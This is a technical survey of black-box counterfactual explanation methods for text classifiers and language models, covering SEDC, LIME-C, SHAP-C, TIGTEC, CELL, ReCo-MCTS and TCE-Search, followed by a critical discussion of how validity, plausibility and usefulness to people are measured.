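An audit, which explains hundreds or thousands of decisions to look for patterns, needs a fixed budget in calls, because a time limit would give different answers on a faster computer. The published results support at least 2,000 calls per text, and more for long texts. To find out how many more, an auditor can double the budget on a sample of her texts until the average distance hardly changes. She should also report how many of her answers are default counterfactuals, since those reflect the collection of texts more than what would change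 the decision.

With a rate-limited classifier, the number of queries determines how long the search takes. At 60 queries a minute, a thousand texts with up to 1,700 queries each could take almost three weeks. If distance is measured in word edits, the search for a text can stop as soon as it finds a counterfactual with one changed word, since no counterfactual can be closer.

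## Other searches that need only the classifier's outputs

In 2014, Martens and Provost published SEDC (search for evidence counterfactuals), a simpler search than TCE-Search. It needs no language model because it only deletes words from a document, stopping when the classifier changes its label. The deleted words are the explanation.

### Deleting words until the label changes

SEDC first deletes each word on its own and records the classifier's score for the original label. If one of these deletions changes the label, the search stops. Otherwise it pairs the word whose deletion lowered the score most with each remaining word and scores the text with each pair deleted. It continues like this, always extending the set of deleted words that has the lowest score so far.

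Suppose a classifier ignores words such as "the" and "is", and gives the review "the plot is dull and the acting is wooden but the music is lovely" a probability of 0.80 for "negative". Deleting "wooden" lowers this to 0.58, deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.62, and deleting "lovely" raises it to 0.93. No single deletion changes the label, so SEDC tries deleting "wooden" together with each other word. Deleting "wooden" and "dull" lowers the probability to 0.35, which changes the label, so those two words are the explanation. The classifier ignores all but six words of the review, so the search takes at most 11 queries.

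In *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) built two alternatives from LIME and SHAP, which score each word's importance to a decision. LIME makes thousands of copies of the text, deletes random words from each, and has the classifier score them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the words present, giving more weight to copies similar to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance. LIME-C, the counterfactual version, deletes the most important word, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the label changes.

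SHAP-C deletes words in the same way but weights the copies differently. If the text has m words and a copy keeps s of them, the weight is

(m − 1) / (C(m, s) · s · (m − s))

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of m. In the six-word example, a copy that keeps one word or five has a weight of 0.167, and a copy that keeps three has 0.028. Nearly empty and nearly complete copies count most because they best isolate the effect of a single word. With these weights, the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

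Ramon and colleagues used 5,000 copies for each explanation. For very short texts, trying every subset of the words would take less computation, since six words have only 64 subsets, but 30 words have over a billion.

Neither importance score guarantees a short explanation. Ramon and colleagues acknowledge an earlier finding by Fernandez, Provost and Han that a word can have a high SHAP score without belonging to a counterfactual, and can belong to one without having a high score. LIME-C and SHAP-C may therefore delete words unnecessarily. SEDC always finds the smallest set of words if the classifier is linear, because each word then adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other words.

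Three of the 13 datasets in the comparison were text: tweets about airlines, tweets sorted by topic, and newsgroup posts labeled by whether they were about atheism. An explanation could have at most 30 words, and SEDC could extend at most 50 sets. On the text datasets, the three methods explained between 99 and 100 percent of the decisions. With a nonlinear support vector machine, the median explanation was one word long for every method, while deleting words more or less at random took two, three and eight words on the three datasets. SEDC was faster, with median times of 0.01 to 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.89 to 1.94 for LIME-C and 0.10 to 2.39 for SHAP-C.

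SEDC did worse on some of the other datasets, which record what people watched, bought or liked. For a neural network that predicted gender from Facebook likes, SEDC explained 70 percent of the decisions, while LIME-C explained 94 percent and SHAP-C 90 percent. With some nonlinear classifiers, no single deletion changes the score. SEDC then picks a feature at random and can use up its 50 extensions on bad choices. The same could happen with a long review that praises a film in several ways, any one of which is enough for a positive label.

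### Is a list of deleted words a counterfactual?

Gilo and Markovitch object that these methods use the word "counterfactual" in an unusual sense, since it usually means a complete object of the other class. In the example, SEDC leaves "the plot is and the acting is but the music is lovely", which no reviewer would write.

The objection is strongest for classifiers that take word order into account. Real reviews seldom have words missing, so a neural network trained on them may change its label because the text is malformed rather than because "dull" is gone. Deletion also can't add evidence. A spam filter will probably label a message about lunch legitimate whichever words one deletes, so SEDC can't explain why the message isn't spam. Ramon and colleagues explained only predictions of the rarer class, for which this problem seldom arises.

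Word lists still have advantages. A random forest that counts words ignores their order, so a text with "dull" and "wooden" deleted is still an ordinary input. A deletion is also easier to interpret than a replacement. If TCE-Search changes "dull" to "entertaining", the label may change because "dull" was removed or because "entertaining" was added. Word lists also have the older claim to the name "counterfactual explanation", since Ramon and colleagues trace such explanations of classifiers back to Martens and Provost.

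An analyst who wants to know which words the label depended on probably needs only a word list, which takes very little computation to produce. If she wants to see a similar review that the classifier would label differently, the removed words have to be replaced with other text.

### Replacing the most important words

TIGTEC, the method of Bhan and colleagues, uses importance scores to decide where to edit and a masked language model to decide what to write there. With the published settings, it extends a text in four steps:

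1. Score how important each word is to the classifier's decision and pick the top four.
2. Blank out each of the four in turn and take the masked model's 50 likeliest words, which gives up to 200 candidates.
3. Compute a cost for each candidate and keep the four cheapest for each blank.
4. Accept the candidates whose target probability is high enough and put the rest in a queue. The cheapest text in the queue is the next one to extend.

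The cost of a candidate x′ is

cost(x′) = α · d(x, x′) − σ(x′, y′)

Here d is the same embedding distance as in TCE-Search, and α = 0.3 sets how much distance matters. Lower scores are better, so a candidate with a target probability of 0.60 and a distance of 0.05, which scores −0.585, beats one with a probability of 0.62 and a distance of 0.15, which scores −0.575. With two classes, TIGTEC accepts a candidate if its target probability is at least 0.65.

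This is nearly the same score TCE-Search uses. Below the threshold, with α = 0.3, it ranks texts in the same order as a TCE-Search run with embedding distance, τ = 0.65 and a heuristic weight of about 0.68. TIGTEC is therefore similar to a single run of weighted A* that edits only four words per text and never lowers the weight.

Bhan and colleagues describe the exploration as a beam search, but unlike the beam search in CLOSS, it can return to earlier candidates because its queue keeps every candidate that survives step 3.

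An extension in TIGTEC takes four calls to the masked model, compared with an estimated 236 language model calls for a 20-word sentence in TCE-Search. But TIGTEC needs up to 200 classifier queries and as many runs of the sentence encoder. It has no plausibility filter and relies on the masked model to suggest sensible words.

TIGTEC is model-agnostic only if it computes importance with SHAP and distance with a separate encoder. Bhan and colleagues also offer a faster importance score based on a transformer's attention weights, and the option of measuring distance with the classifier's own embeddings, but both require white-box access. They warn that a sentiment classifier's embeddings make any two texts with the same sentiment look similar, whatever their topics. When the search has to change the sentiment, this distance would penalise that change.

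In tests with a neural classifier on 1,000 film reviews of up to 100 words, the white-box version found a counterfactual for 98.2 percent of the reviews and the model-agnostic version for 92.7 percent. Both changed between 4 and 5 percent of the words. The gap is hard to attribute because the model-agnostic version differs in three ways: it uses SHAP, it uses a masked model without fine-tuning, and it computes importance scores only once because SHAP is slow. In separate tests of each choice, the success rates differed by only 0.6, 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points.

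Choosing the right words to change matters more. TIGTEC changed an average of 9.4 percent of the text when it picked words at random, compared with 4.4 percent when it used SHAP and 4.2 percent when it used attention. These averages are rough because each trial run covered only 20 texts, but the difference is large.

### Explaining a reply instead of a label

A chatbot returns text, so there is no class for a rewrite to reach. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the class label with a scoring function g that compares the model's replies to two prompts:

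minimise f(x, x′) subject to g(x, LLM(x), LLM(x′)) ≥ δ

LLM(x) is the reply to prompt x, f counts how many passages of the prompt have changed, and δ is a threshold. If g returned a classifier's probability for the target label and δ were τ, this would be almost the same problem as for a classifier. The experiments used three scoring functions:

- The preference score uses a separate model that rates how helpful each reply is, and subtracts one rating from the other.
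- The contradiction score is the estimated probability that the new reply contradicts the original one, minus the probability that the original contradicts itself, which should be close to zero.
- The summary score is 0.2 · a + 0.8 · (1 − b), where a is the word overlap between the two documents and b the overlap between their summaries. It is high when a small change to the document produces a very different summary.

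In one example, a user asked a model about right-wing conservatism, and the model replied that political trends are complex. When the prompt mentioned only conservatism, the model's reply contradicted the first.

The simpler of Luss and colleagues' two search methods, m-CELL, splits the prompt into n passages of one or more words, replaces each passage in turn, and keeps the change with the highest score. It then repeats this with the remaining passages, much as Chemmengath and colleagues' CAT edits texts for classifiers. In the worst case this takes n(n + 1)/2 calls, or 5,050 for a document of 100 passages.

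The other method, CELL, has a fixed budget of B calls to the model it explains. It divides them into rounds of about B / log B calls. For a budget of 1,024 calls and logarithms to base 2, a round has about 102 calls, and the first one works as follows:

1. Make four "seeds", each a copy of the prompt with one passage replaced.
2. Make 12 variants of each seed by replacing one more passage, send all 48 to the model, and score the replies.
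3. If the best score reaches δ, return that prompt and its reply.
4. Otherwise, take the two best variants as new seeds and make 25 variants of each, which takes another 50 calls.
5. If none of these reaches δ either, start a new round.

The second round starts with eight seeds and halves their number twice. From then on, a chosen share of the seeds comes from prompts that earlier rounds changed, and the rest come from the original. When the budget runs out, CELL returns the best prompt it found. Halving the seeds while making more variants of each lets CELL start broadly and then concentrate on the prompts that score well.

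In the published pseudocode, CELL never sends the seeds to the model, so the smallest change it can test is two passages, unless the replacement restores the original words. It also doesn't use the distance f to choose which prompts to keep. Both factors probably contribute to CELL's slightly larger edits.

On 500 prompts about moral questions, with Llama 3.1 8B, one-word passages and the preference score, CELL succeeded for 89 percent and m-CELL for 85 percent. CELL edited 16 percent of the words and m-CELL 12 percent. With two-word passages, the success rates rose to 95 and 90 percent, and the edits to 21 and 19 percent of the words. Contradictions were harder to find. With two-word passages, CELL found one for 71 percent of the prompts and m-CELL for 59 percent.

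CELL's advantage is clearest on long texts. When Luss and colleagues explained summaries of news articles, the number of calls kept rising with length for m-CELL but levelled off for CELL.

They also asked a language model to edit the prompt directly so that the reply would change. A separate classifier found a contradiction in 12 to 15 percent of the replies to these prompts, depending on the model's temperature (how random its output is), and in 75 to 85 percent of the replies to CELL's prompts. The direct method makes one attempt and does not check the reply, so the difference is stronger evidence for testing candidates than for CELL's particular search.

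CELL could also explain a text classifier, with its budget limiting the number of classifier queries. This would suit a user who pays for each query, but the budget doesn't count calls to the model that fills the gaps.

### Looking for many answers

ReCo-MCTS, the method used in Tabei's experiments with a budget of 30 language model calls, searches for as many different counterfactuals as possible. Having several helps because a rejected loan applicant, for example, may be unable to make the changes in the nearest one.

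It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a version of the application, and the root is the original. To choose where to continue, the search moves down from the root to the child with the highest value of

W/N + √2 · √(ln N_parent / N)

N is the number of times the search has updated the child, W is the sum of the child's rewards, and N_parent is the number of times the search has updated its parent. The first term favours children with high average rewards, and the second favours children the search has rarely tried. Suppose a parent has 12 updates. A child with 10 updates and an average reward of 0.6 scores 1.30, while a child with 2 updates and an average reward of 0.2 scores 1.78, so the search tries the second child next.

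At the chosen node, a language model proposes five sets of changes in one call. Its prompt includes the original application, the current version, the rules for each feature, and a record of recent attempts with their results. The program discards proposals that break the rules, and the classifier scores the others. Each proposal then earns a reward:

r = gate(p) · (p + 0.5 · P + 0.5 · S + 0.2 · N′) / 2.2

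Here p is the target probability, P is higher for versions closer to the original, S is higher when fewer features have changed, and N′ is higher for versions unlike the counterfactuals already found. The gate is a smooth switch around p = 0.5. It multiplies the reward by 0.12 at p = 0.3 and by 0.88 at p = 0.7, so a version that is close to the original but far from approval gets little reward. The program adds the reward to every node between the proposal and the root. After 30 calls, it returns every valid version it found.

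On four datasets about loans, credit and income, with 100 cases each, ReCo-MCTS found an average of 75 different counterfactuals per case, while the older method DiCE found 21. But ReCo-MCTS changed about four features per counterfactual, and DiCE changed only about two. When each ReCo-MCTS proposal was limited to one changed feature, the method changed 2.8 features per counterfactual and found 52.5 counterfactuals per case.

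Tabei tested the method on tables and not on text, and names work beyond small tables as a future step. A version for text would need several changes:

- **Edits.** The prompt lists every feature with its permitted values, which a text doesn't have. The language model would have to propose replacements for words or phrases, and a limit on word edits could take the place of the limit of five changed features.
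- **Rules.** A program can easily check that an income is within range. For text, it would need something like the plausibility filter in TCE-Search.
- **Distance.** The current one combines scaled differences between numbers with the share of categories that changed. Word edits or an embedding distance could replace it, but the reward weights would probably need adjusting.
- **Counting.** Tabei counts two versions as the same if their categories match and their numbers fall into the same ranges. For text, someone has to decide whether "the food was awful" and "the food was terrible" are two counterfactuals or one.

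Deciding what counts as different is probably the hardest of these, because swapping synonyms could inflate the count without telling the user anything new.

### The designs side by side

Another black-box method, xSPELLS, by Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020), represents a text as a point in a numerical space, fits a decision tree to the area around it, and returns nearby texts of the other class. It measures closeness as the straight-line distance between points, so a user can't directly request the fewest word edits.

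The table compares the searches that edit their input directly. The limits are those of the published experiments.

| Method | Edit unit | Search order | Stopping rule | Distance the user can set | Budget the user can set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | Delete one word | Set of deletions with the lowest score for the original label | First label change, 30 words, 50 extensions or 5 minutes | None (fewest deletions) | Extensions, time |
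| LIME-C, SHAP-C | Delete one word | Fixed ranking by importance | First label change, 30 words or 5 minutes | None (fewest deletions) | Number of copies, time |
| TIGTEC | Replace one word | Lowest cost, editing only the four most important words | Three counterfactuals or a limit on texts tried | Embedding distance, with a choice of encoder and weight | Number of texts tried |
| CELL | Replace a passage | Variants of the best-scoring prompts | First score above the threshold, or budget spent | None during the search | Calls to the explained model |
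| ReCo-MCTS | Change up to three table values | Average reward plus a bonus for neglected branches | 30 language model calls | Part of the reward | Language model calls |
| TCE-Search | Replace, insert or delete one word | Weighted A* with a falling weight | User stops it, or budget spent | Any function of two texts | Language model calls or time |

Extra compute affects these methods differently because their stopping rules differ. SEDC and CELL stop at the first success, so a larger budget helps them explain more cases but does not shorten the explanations they find. ReCo-MCTS uses extra calls to find more alternatives. Only TCE-Search uses them to find counterfactuals closer to the original text. SEDC could also search for closer counterfactuals, since Ramon and colleagues chose to stop it early and left the trade-off between time and quality for later work.

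TCE-Search could use importance scores, as the deletion methods and TIGTEC do. It already ranks the sentences of a long review by removing each one, and it could rank words the same way, using one classifier query per word. If it edited only the four highest-ranked words of a 20-word sentence and made no insertions, an extension would take at most about 60 language model calls instead of 236, and the standard budget would allow 33 extensions instead of eight. But it could miss rewrites that depend on an insertion or on a word that matters only in combination with others. TIGTEC's results show that important words are better targets than random ones, but Bhan and colleagues did not compare editing a few words with editing all of them.

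## How validity and plausibility are measured

Researchers compare these methods by how many labels they flip, how far the rewrites are from the originals, and how natural the rewrites read. They compute these scores differently from paper to paper, so the same rewrites can score well in one paper and poorly in another.

### Flip rates

Ross and colleagues count a rewrite as a success only if the classifier gives it the target label. Kalyvas and colleagues accept any label other than the original, which can raise the flip rate when there are more than two classes.

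Suppose a method rewrites 100 business stories as sports stories, and the classifier also has a technology class. The classifier labels 50 of the rewrites sports, 20 technology and 30 still business. It gives 35 of those 50 sports rewrites a sports probability above 0.65.

| What counts as a flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Any label other than business | 70% |
| Sports | 50% |
| Sports, with a probability above 0.65 | 35% |

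The choice of target label also affects how often labels flip. Ross and colleagues always target the label that the classifier ranks second for the original text, which is usually the easiest to reach. With these targets, their editor MiCE flipped 99.2 percent of the labels on newsgroup posts with six possible topics. Random targets would probably have been harder to reach.

Papers also divide by different totals when they calculate validity. Wang and colleagues' survey defines it as the share of generated rewrites that receive the target label. If a method returns nothing for 20 of 100 texts and 72 of its 80 rewrites are valid, its validity is 90 percent, but it has explained only 72 percent of the texts. Any method scores 100 percent if it discards its failed rewrites before validity is calculated.

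Some papers limit how much of a text a rewrite may change. Pope and Fern counted a text as a failure if a method could not flip the model's prediction by changing at most 15 percent of the text's tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). Raising this limit raises the flip rate, so flip rates are comparable only at the same limit.

The choice of starting label can also distort the flip rate. One common formula compares the classifier's label for the rewrite with the true label of the original text. If the classifier mislabels 10 percent of the originals, a method that returns every text unchanged gets a flip rate of 10 percent. A rewrite that moves a mislabelled text to its true label counts as a failure, even though the classifier's decision changed. An explanation should start from the label the classifier gave. Pope and Fern did this and kept the mislabelled texts in their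 test. The software they used for the adversarial methods skips such texts by default, which leaves out the decisions a developer most wants to understand.

### The classifier's label and the human label

A counterfactual explanation has to change the label assigned by the classifier it explains, even if a human reader would disagree with the new label. The instructions for raters in *iFlip* include the rewrite "The company reported lower profits this sports quarter", which counts as a counterfactual because the classifier's label changes from business to sports, although a person would still label the story as business.

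MiCE edited a film review that praises the acting and the characters and ends with "7/10". It changed little more than the score, to "4/10", and the classifier switched from positive to negative, though a human would still read the review as overwhelmingly positive. The edit is a good explanation because it shows that the classifier's prediction can depend on the score rather than the prose.

The same text would be a bad training example. Training a better classifier on counterfactuals requires texts whose true label has changed, and "negative" is the wrong label for a warm review with a low score. Ross and colleagues warn that adding their edits directly to the training data could reinforce the faults that the edits expose.

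### Who judges the flip when there is no classifier to explain

When counterfactuals are meant as training data, there may be no particular classifier to test them on, so someone has to decide the new label. People are the obvious choice, but they are slow. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a project in which editing and checking one text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. Many researchers therefore use a model as the judge, and recent work often uses the same language model to write and judge the counterfactuals.

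Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested which judge models agree best with people. Five language models used two prompting methods to write counterfactuals for news topics, film reviews and SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen models then labelled the counterfactuals. Ninety native English speakers labelled a sample of 45 texts per dataset from each of the five models that wrote them.

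For each kind of judge, the researchers counted how often its flip rate was closest to the human rate and how often it was furthest away. Judges from a different model family with no extra training on the dataset did best, and were closest 2.17 times as often as they were furthest. For independent judges fine-tuned on the dataset, the ratio was only 0.54, although they generally had the highest accuracy on ordinary texts. A judge's accuracy on ordinary texts is therefore a poor guide to how well it labels half-changed ones. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned judges had seen too much of the same data.

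Even the best judge differed from people by an average of about 23 percentage points. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, since the standard error of a flip rate is about 7 points with 45 texts. But the human labels were also noisy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 between raters. Kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that raters reach, so if two raters would agree by chance half the time, 0.55 means that they agreed on about 78 percent of the texts.

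The paper defines its reported differences as the judge's flip rate minus the human rate, but this can't be right, because the judges would then have flip rates of up to 162 percent on SNLI. If the subtraction is reversed, the judges found fewer flips than people did on SNLI and for most of the news stories, but more on most of the film reviews. A model that judges film reviews may well call a text negative after one or two words have changed, while people still see a mixed review. On SNLI, people judged that every sampled text had flipped, for all five writers and both methods. This is odd because the raters often disagreed, so the SNLI gaps may be unreliable.

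The advice to use an independent judge does not apply when a language model explains its own decisions, as in the experiments by Kalyvas and colleagues. In that case, the same model has to label the rewrite because its decision is the one being explained.

### How failures change the averages

Suppose a method flips 60 percent of the texts at an average distance of 0.3, and finds nothing for the rest. If only the successes count, its score is 0.3. If each failure counts as the nearest training text of the target class, and these are at an average distance of 0.9, the score is

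0.6 · 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.54

Gilo and Markovitch use the second kind of average. In their 2024 comparison, they substituted the default counterfactual whenever a method failed. Pope and Fern average only the successes and report the failure rate alongside. Ross and colleagues also report the flip rate separately, but do not say how failures enter the average distance. The difference hardly matters for film reviews, where MiCE flipped every label, but MiCE failed on 8.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions, where its average distance was 0.331. If that average covers only the successes, counting each failure as 0.9 would raise it to 0.379.

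Averaging distance over successes alone favors methods that fail on hard texts. Suppose one method flips 60 of 100 texts at a distance of 0.3, and a second flips the same 60 at the same distance, plus 30 harder ones at 0.5. The second method is at least as good on every text, but its average over successes is worse, at 0.37 compared with 0.3. Counting each failure as 0.9 gives the second method 0.42 and the first 0.54, which ranks them correctly.

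Pope and Fern's results show this effect. One of the adversarial methods they tested, BAE, replaces words with suggestions from a masked language model. On short film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier, BAE changed 4.6 percent of the tokens on average, and an improved version of HotFlip changed 5.1 percent. These averages leave out failures, and BAE failed on 69.4 percent of the reviews, compared with 7.1 percent for HotFlip. If each failure counts as 15 percent, the maximum edit allowed, BAE's average becomes 11.8 percent and HotFlip's 5.8. When Pope and Fern removed the rules that keep BAE from changing a text's meaning, its failure rate fell to 16.6 percent and its average edit grew to 5.7 percent. Part of that growth probably comes from harder reviews entering the average.

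Substituting defaults makes the score depend on the collection of texts. In the example with a score of 0.54, a larger collection might lower the average default from 0.9 to 0.7, which would improve the score to 0.46 without any change to the method. A single average also hides whether a method makes large edits or fails often. Papers can avoid both problems by reporting the share of successes, the average distance of the successes and the average distance of the defaults, from which a reader can compute either score.

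Another option is to compare methods only on texts that all of them flipped. Pope and Fern did this when they asked people to rank rewrites. This puts the methods on equal terms but leaves only texts that even the weakest method could flip.

### Loss ratios and perplexity

Most papers measure plausibility with a language model. For a text of n tokens, the average loss is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before tᵢ)

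where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. The measures in common use all start from a loss:

- The loss ratio, which TCE-Search also uses in its filter, is the loss of the rewrite divided by the loss of the original.
- Ross and colleagues use a masked language model. They make one copy of the text for each token, hide a different token in each copy, and average the model's loss over the copies. They then divide the result for the edited text by the result for the original.
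- Perplexity is e raised to the power L. Pope and Fern report it for GPT-2, and so does most later work, including papers from 2026.

For both ratios, a value of 1 means that the model finds the two texts equally likely per token.

Averaging the loss over tokens dilutes the effect of an absurd word, just as it does for a wrong article such as the one in "an terrible meal". If one absurd word adds 8 to the total loss, the rewrite is about 3,000 times less probable than the original, but the average spreads that increase over every token.

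| | 20-token text | 200-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of the original | 60 | 600 |
| Total loss of the rewrite | 68 | 608 |
| Loss ratio | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Ratio of perplexities | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| Absurd words allowed by a limit of 1.5 on the loss ratio | 3 | 37 |

Both rewrites pass TCE-Search's limit of 1.5. Perplexity rises more sharply because it is exponential, but it also averages the mistake over the whole text. The difference between the total losses is 8 for both texts, so it would detect single bad words better, although it would also penalise rewrites that need several ordinary changes.

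The papers on TCE-Search do not say whether the loss is averaged over the tokens or summed. The choice does not affect the ratio when the number of tokens stays the same, but it does for insertions and deletions. Inserting three ordinary words with a loss of 3.0 each into the 20-token text would leave an averaged ratio at 1.0 but raise a summed ratio to 1.15, which is worse than the 1.13 for an absurd word. Deleting three such words would lower a summed ratio to 0.85. The usual software for GPT-2 returns the average, so Gilo and Markovitch probably used that, but anyone who rebuilds the filter should check.

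An averaged loss has the opposite weakness, because predictable padding can hide a mistake. If the rewrite with the absurd word gains ten predictable tokens with a loss of 1.0 each, its total loss is 78 over 30 tokens, an average of 2.6. The ratio is 0.87, so the padded text appears more natural than the original.

In *CFE2*, Xu, Lamba and colleagues (2024) rewrite a search query so that the search engine swaps the order of two documents. They score the new query by dividing its GPT-2 perplexity by that of the original, with 1 as the supposed ideal, and note that longer texts tend to get lower perplexity. One of their baselines uses a real sentence from the lower-ranked document as the new query, yet its ratios were between 0.25 and 0.62. A ratio far below 1 can therefore mean that the rewrite is longer or more ordinary than the original, and does not necessarily indicate a problem.

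The printed formula also differs from the standard one by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. Under this formula, an absurd word would add almost nothing to the total loss, since its probability is close to 0. The results suggest that the program computed ordinary perplexity, because queries with missing words got ratios of 3.2 to 5.4, as one would expect of garbled text.

Perplexity also depends on factors unrelated to plausibility. In Pope and Fern's experiments, rewrites for the BERT classifier had higher perplexity than rewrites for RoBERTa. For CLOSS on film reviews, the figures were 98.9 for BERT and 72.4 for RoBERTa. They attribute this to capital letters, which their BERT model ignores but GPT-2 does not. This makes it hard to compare the perplexity of rewrites for different classifiers.

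People's judgements only partly match perplexity. Pope and Fern had eight people rank the rewrites of CLOSS, HotFlip and another adversarial method, BERT-Attack, for grammatical correctness on 100 short reviews. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.54 for CLOSS, 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for HotFlip. The perplexities for the same classifier were 98.9, 120 and 129. By perplexity, BERT-Attack is closer to HotFlip than to CLOSS, but people ranked it close to CLOSS and far ahead of HotFlip. The comparison is rough because the perplexities cover all the texts that each method flipped, not just the 100 that people ranked.

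### When the filter and the score are the same

Wang and colleagues warn that methods that filter their rewrites with GPT-2 often beat unfiltered methods on fluency scores. TCE-Search, for example, has a filter that limits the same loss ratio used to score its fluency. MiCE has a similar problem. Its editor is a fine-tuned T5-base, and its fluency is scored with T5-base without the fine-tuning, which is likely to assign high probability to the editor's text.

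This may explain a strange result in Ross and colleagues' comparison of MiCE with human editors. On 76 film reviews that people had rewritten to change the sentiment, the human edits had an average ratio of 1.01 and the MiCE edits 0.949. People did better if the ideal ratio is 1, but MiCE did better if a lower loss means more natural text. It seems unlikely that a program wrote more natural English than people, so a ratio below 1 is weak evidence of good writing.

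In 2024, Gilo and Markovitch reported average loss ratios between 1.02 and 1.20 on their eight datasets. In 2022, the full method's averages ranged from 1.03 on film plots to 1.18 on news. These averages are well below the limit of 1.5, so the filter alone does not explain them. Most rewrites are probably close to the originals in probability, but the average can be near 1 even when some rewrites are bad. In the 20-token example, one absurd word raises the ratio by 0.13. If three in ten rewrites contained one absurd word and the rest were as natural as the originals, the average would be 1.04, the 2022 figure for film review sentences. An average of 1.18 would allow for more than one absurd word in every rewrite.

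### What people thought of the rewrites

In 2022, Gilo and Markovitch also had crowd workers from the United States, Britain or Australia rate 50 film review sentences and their rewrites. Three workers rated each text, scoring from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was "a correctly written movie review". The originals averaged 3.66 and the rewrites 3.57. The difference was not significant in a paired t-test, which compares each original with its own rewrite.

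The 2024 study again used 50 film review sentences with three raters each, but the question and the raters were different. The originals again averaged 3.66, and the rewrites averaged 3.33. This gap is more than three times as large as in 2022. The increase may come from the new version of the search, the new question or chance, and the two studies don't show which.

A result that is not significant means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, so the result does not show that two things are equal. Gilo and Markovitch did not publish how much the differences varied from pair to pair. If their standard deviation was 1 point, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 2022 gap with 50 pairs would run from −0.19 to 0.37. This interval includes 0, so the gap is not significant, but it also includes the gap of 0.33 that the 2024 study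 measured. Under the same assumption, a test on 50 pairs would miss a true gap of 0.33 more than a third of the time.

To show that rewrites are practically as good as originals, researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, for example 0.2 points, and show that the whole interval lies within it. If the measured gap stayed at 0.09, this would take about 320 pairs.

With many ratings, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. On a five-point scale, people rated the fluency of queries from CFE2 at 3.83 on average and those from the closest competing method at 3.76. Xu and colleagues report a p-value of about one in a hundred billion for this difference, so it is almost certainly real, but few users would notice a difference of 0.07 points.

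Both human studies of TCE-Search covered only film review sentences, which are short and need few edits. The 2022 loss ratio for these sentences was among the lowest of the eight datasets. No study has asked people about the rewrites of news headlines or longer reviews, which are more likely to read badly.

### Whether counterfactuals help people

A rewrite can be valid, close to the original and plausible without helping anyone understand the classifier. Gilo and Markovitch did not test whether TCE-Search's rewrites help. In 2022 they said this was because such experiments are highly complex, and in 2024 they left the question to future work.

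The usual test is whether an explanation helps a person predict what the model will do with other inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A person reads an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed input or says that the explanation does not allow a guess. A good explanation lets people predict the outputs for many changed inputs, and those predictions are correct.

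People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so the test needs a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor guesses first without the explanation and then with it, and the gain in accuracy is the explanation's effect. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used the same idea to test five explanation methods with more than 2,100 responses from people. LIME improved predictions for both new and changed inputs on tabular data, but no method clearly improved both on text. People rated explanations that combined several methods among the best, but these explanations did not clearly improve predictions.

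Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Some volunteers changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question. The study tested GPT-4's accounts of its own reasoning rather than rewritten inputs, so the result applies to TCE-Search only indirectly.

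*Would this change your answer?* (2026) is closer, because its explanations name changes that would alter a model's behaviour. Other language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, stood in for people predicting that behaviour. Explanations from untrained models did not help them. Explanations from models trained for the task helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the trained models confidently named changes that often did not alter the behaviour. TCE-Search can't make this mistake, since it checks each rewrite with the classifier. A user can still generalise wrongly from a correct rewrite, for example by concluding that a classifier always treats "dull" as negative.

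Few studies test the rewritten inputs themselves, and some measure something else. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), people could not predict how a model would label Polyjuice's rewrites. Polyjuice's developers concluded that the rewrites reveal possible weaknesses in the model. The result suggests that the rewrites are surprising, but not that they help people understand the model better. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021), three engineers and researchers at Facebook said whether they found the explanations helpful and tried to tell correct warnings about code from false ones. Three people are too few to settle either question.

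Evidence from domains other than text is mixed. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews earlier experiments. In one, counterfactuals influenced people's responses to biased classifiers more than three other kinds of explanation did. In another, people who saw counterfactuals predicted test cases no better than people who saw no explanation. In a third, people took longer and made more mistakes on tasks that used counterfactuals.

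Two studies of game-playing programs differed on whether counterfactuals help people with practical tasks. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people were significantly better at telling which of two programs was flawed when they saw game situations in which the program would have acted differently. Situations chosen by a nearest-neighbour method helped as much as generated ones, which is relevant to TCE-Search because its default counterfactual is also a nearest neighbour. In *ACTER* (2024), which showed changes to a program's earlier actions, counterfactuals did not help non-experts find and correct failures, although participants rated these explanations higher on every quality scale.

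Closeness and plausibility may also differ in how much they help users. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), people played an abstract game in which they chose plants to make a pack grow, and got counterfactuals as feedback. Those who saw the closest counterfactuals did better than those who saw counterfactuals chosen to resemble the data. The study suggests that beginners gain nothing from typicality because they can't tell which combinations are typical, and that the larger changes are harder to follow. Unlike these beginners, readers of film reviews know what a normal sentence is like, so an implausible rewrite could distract them.

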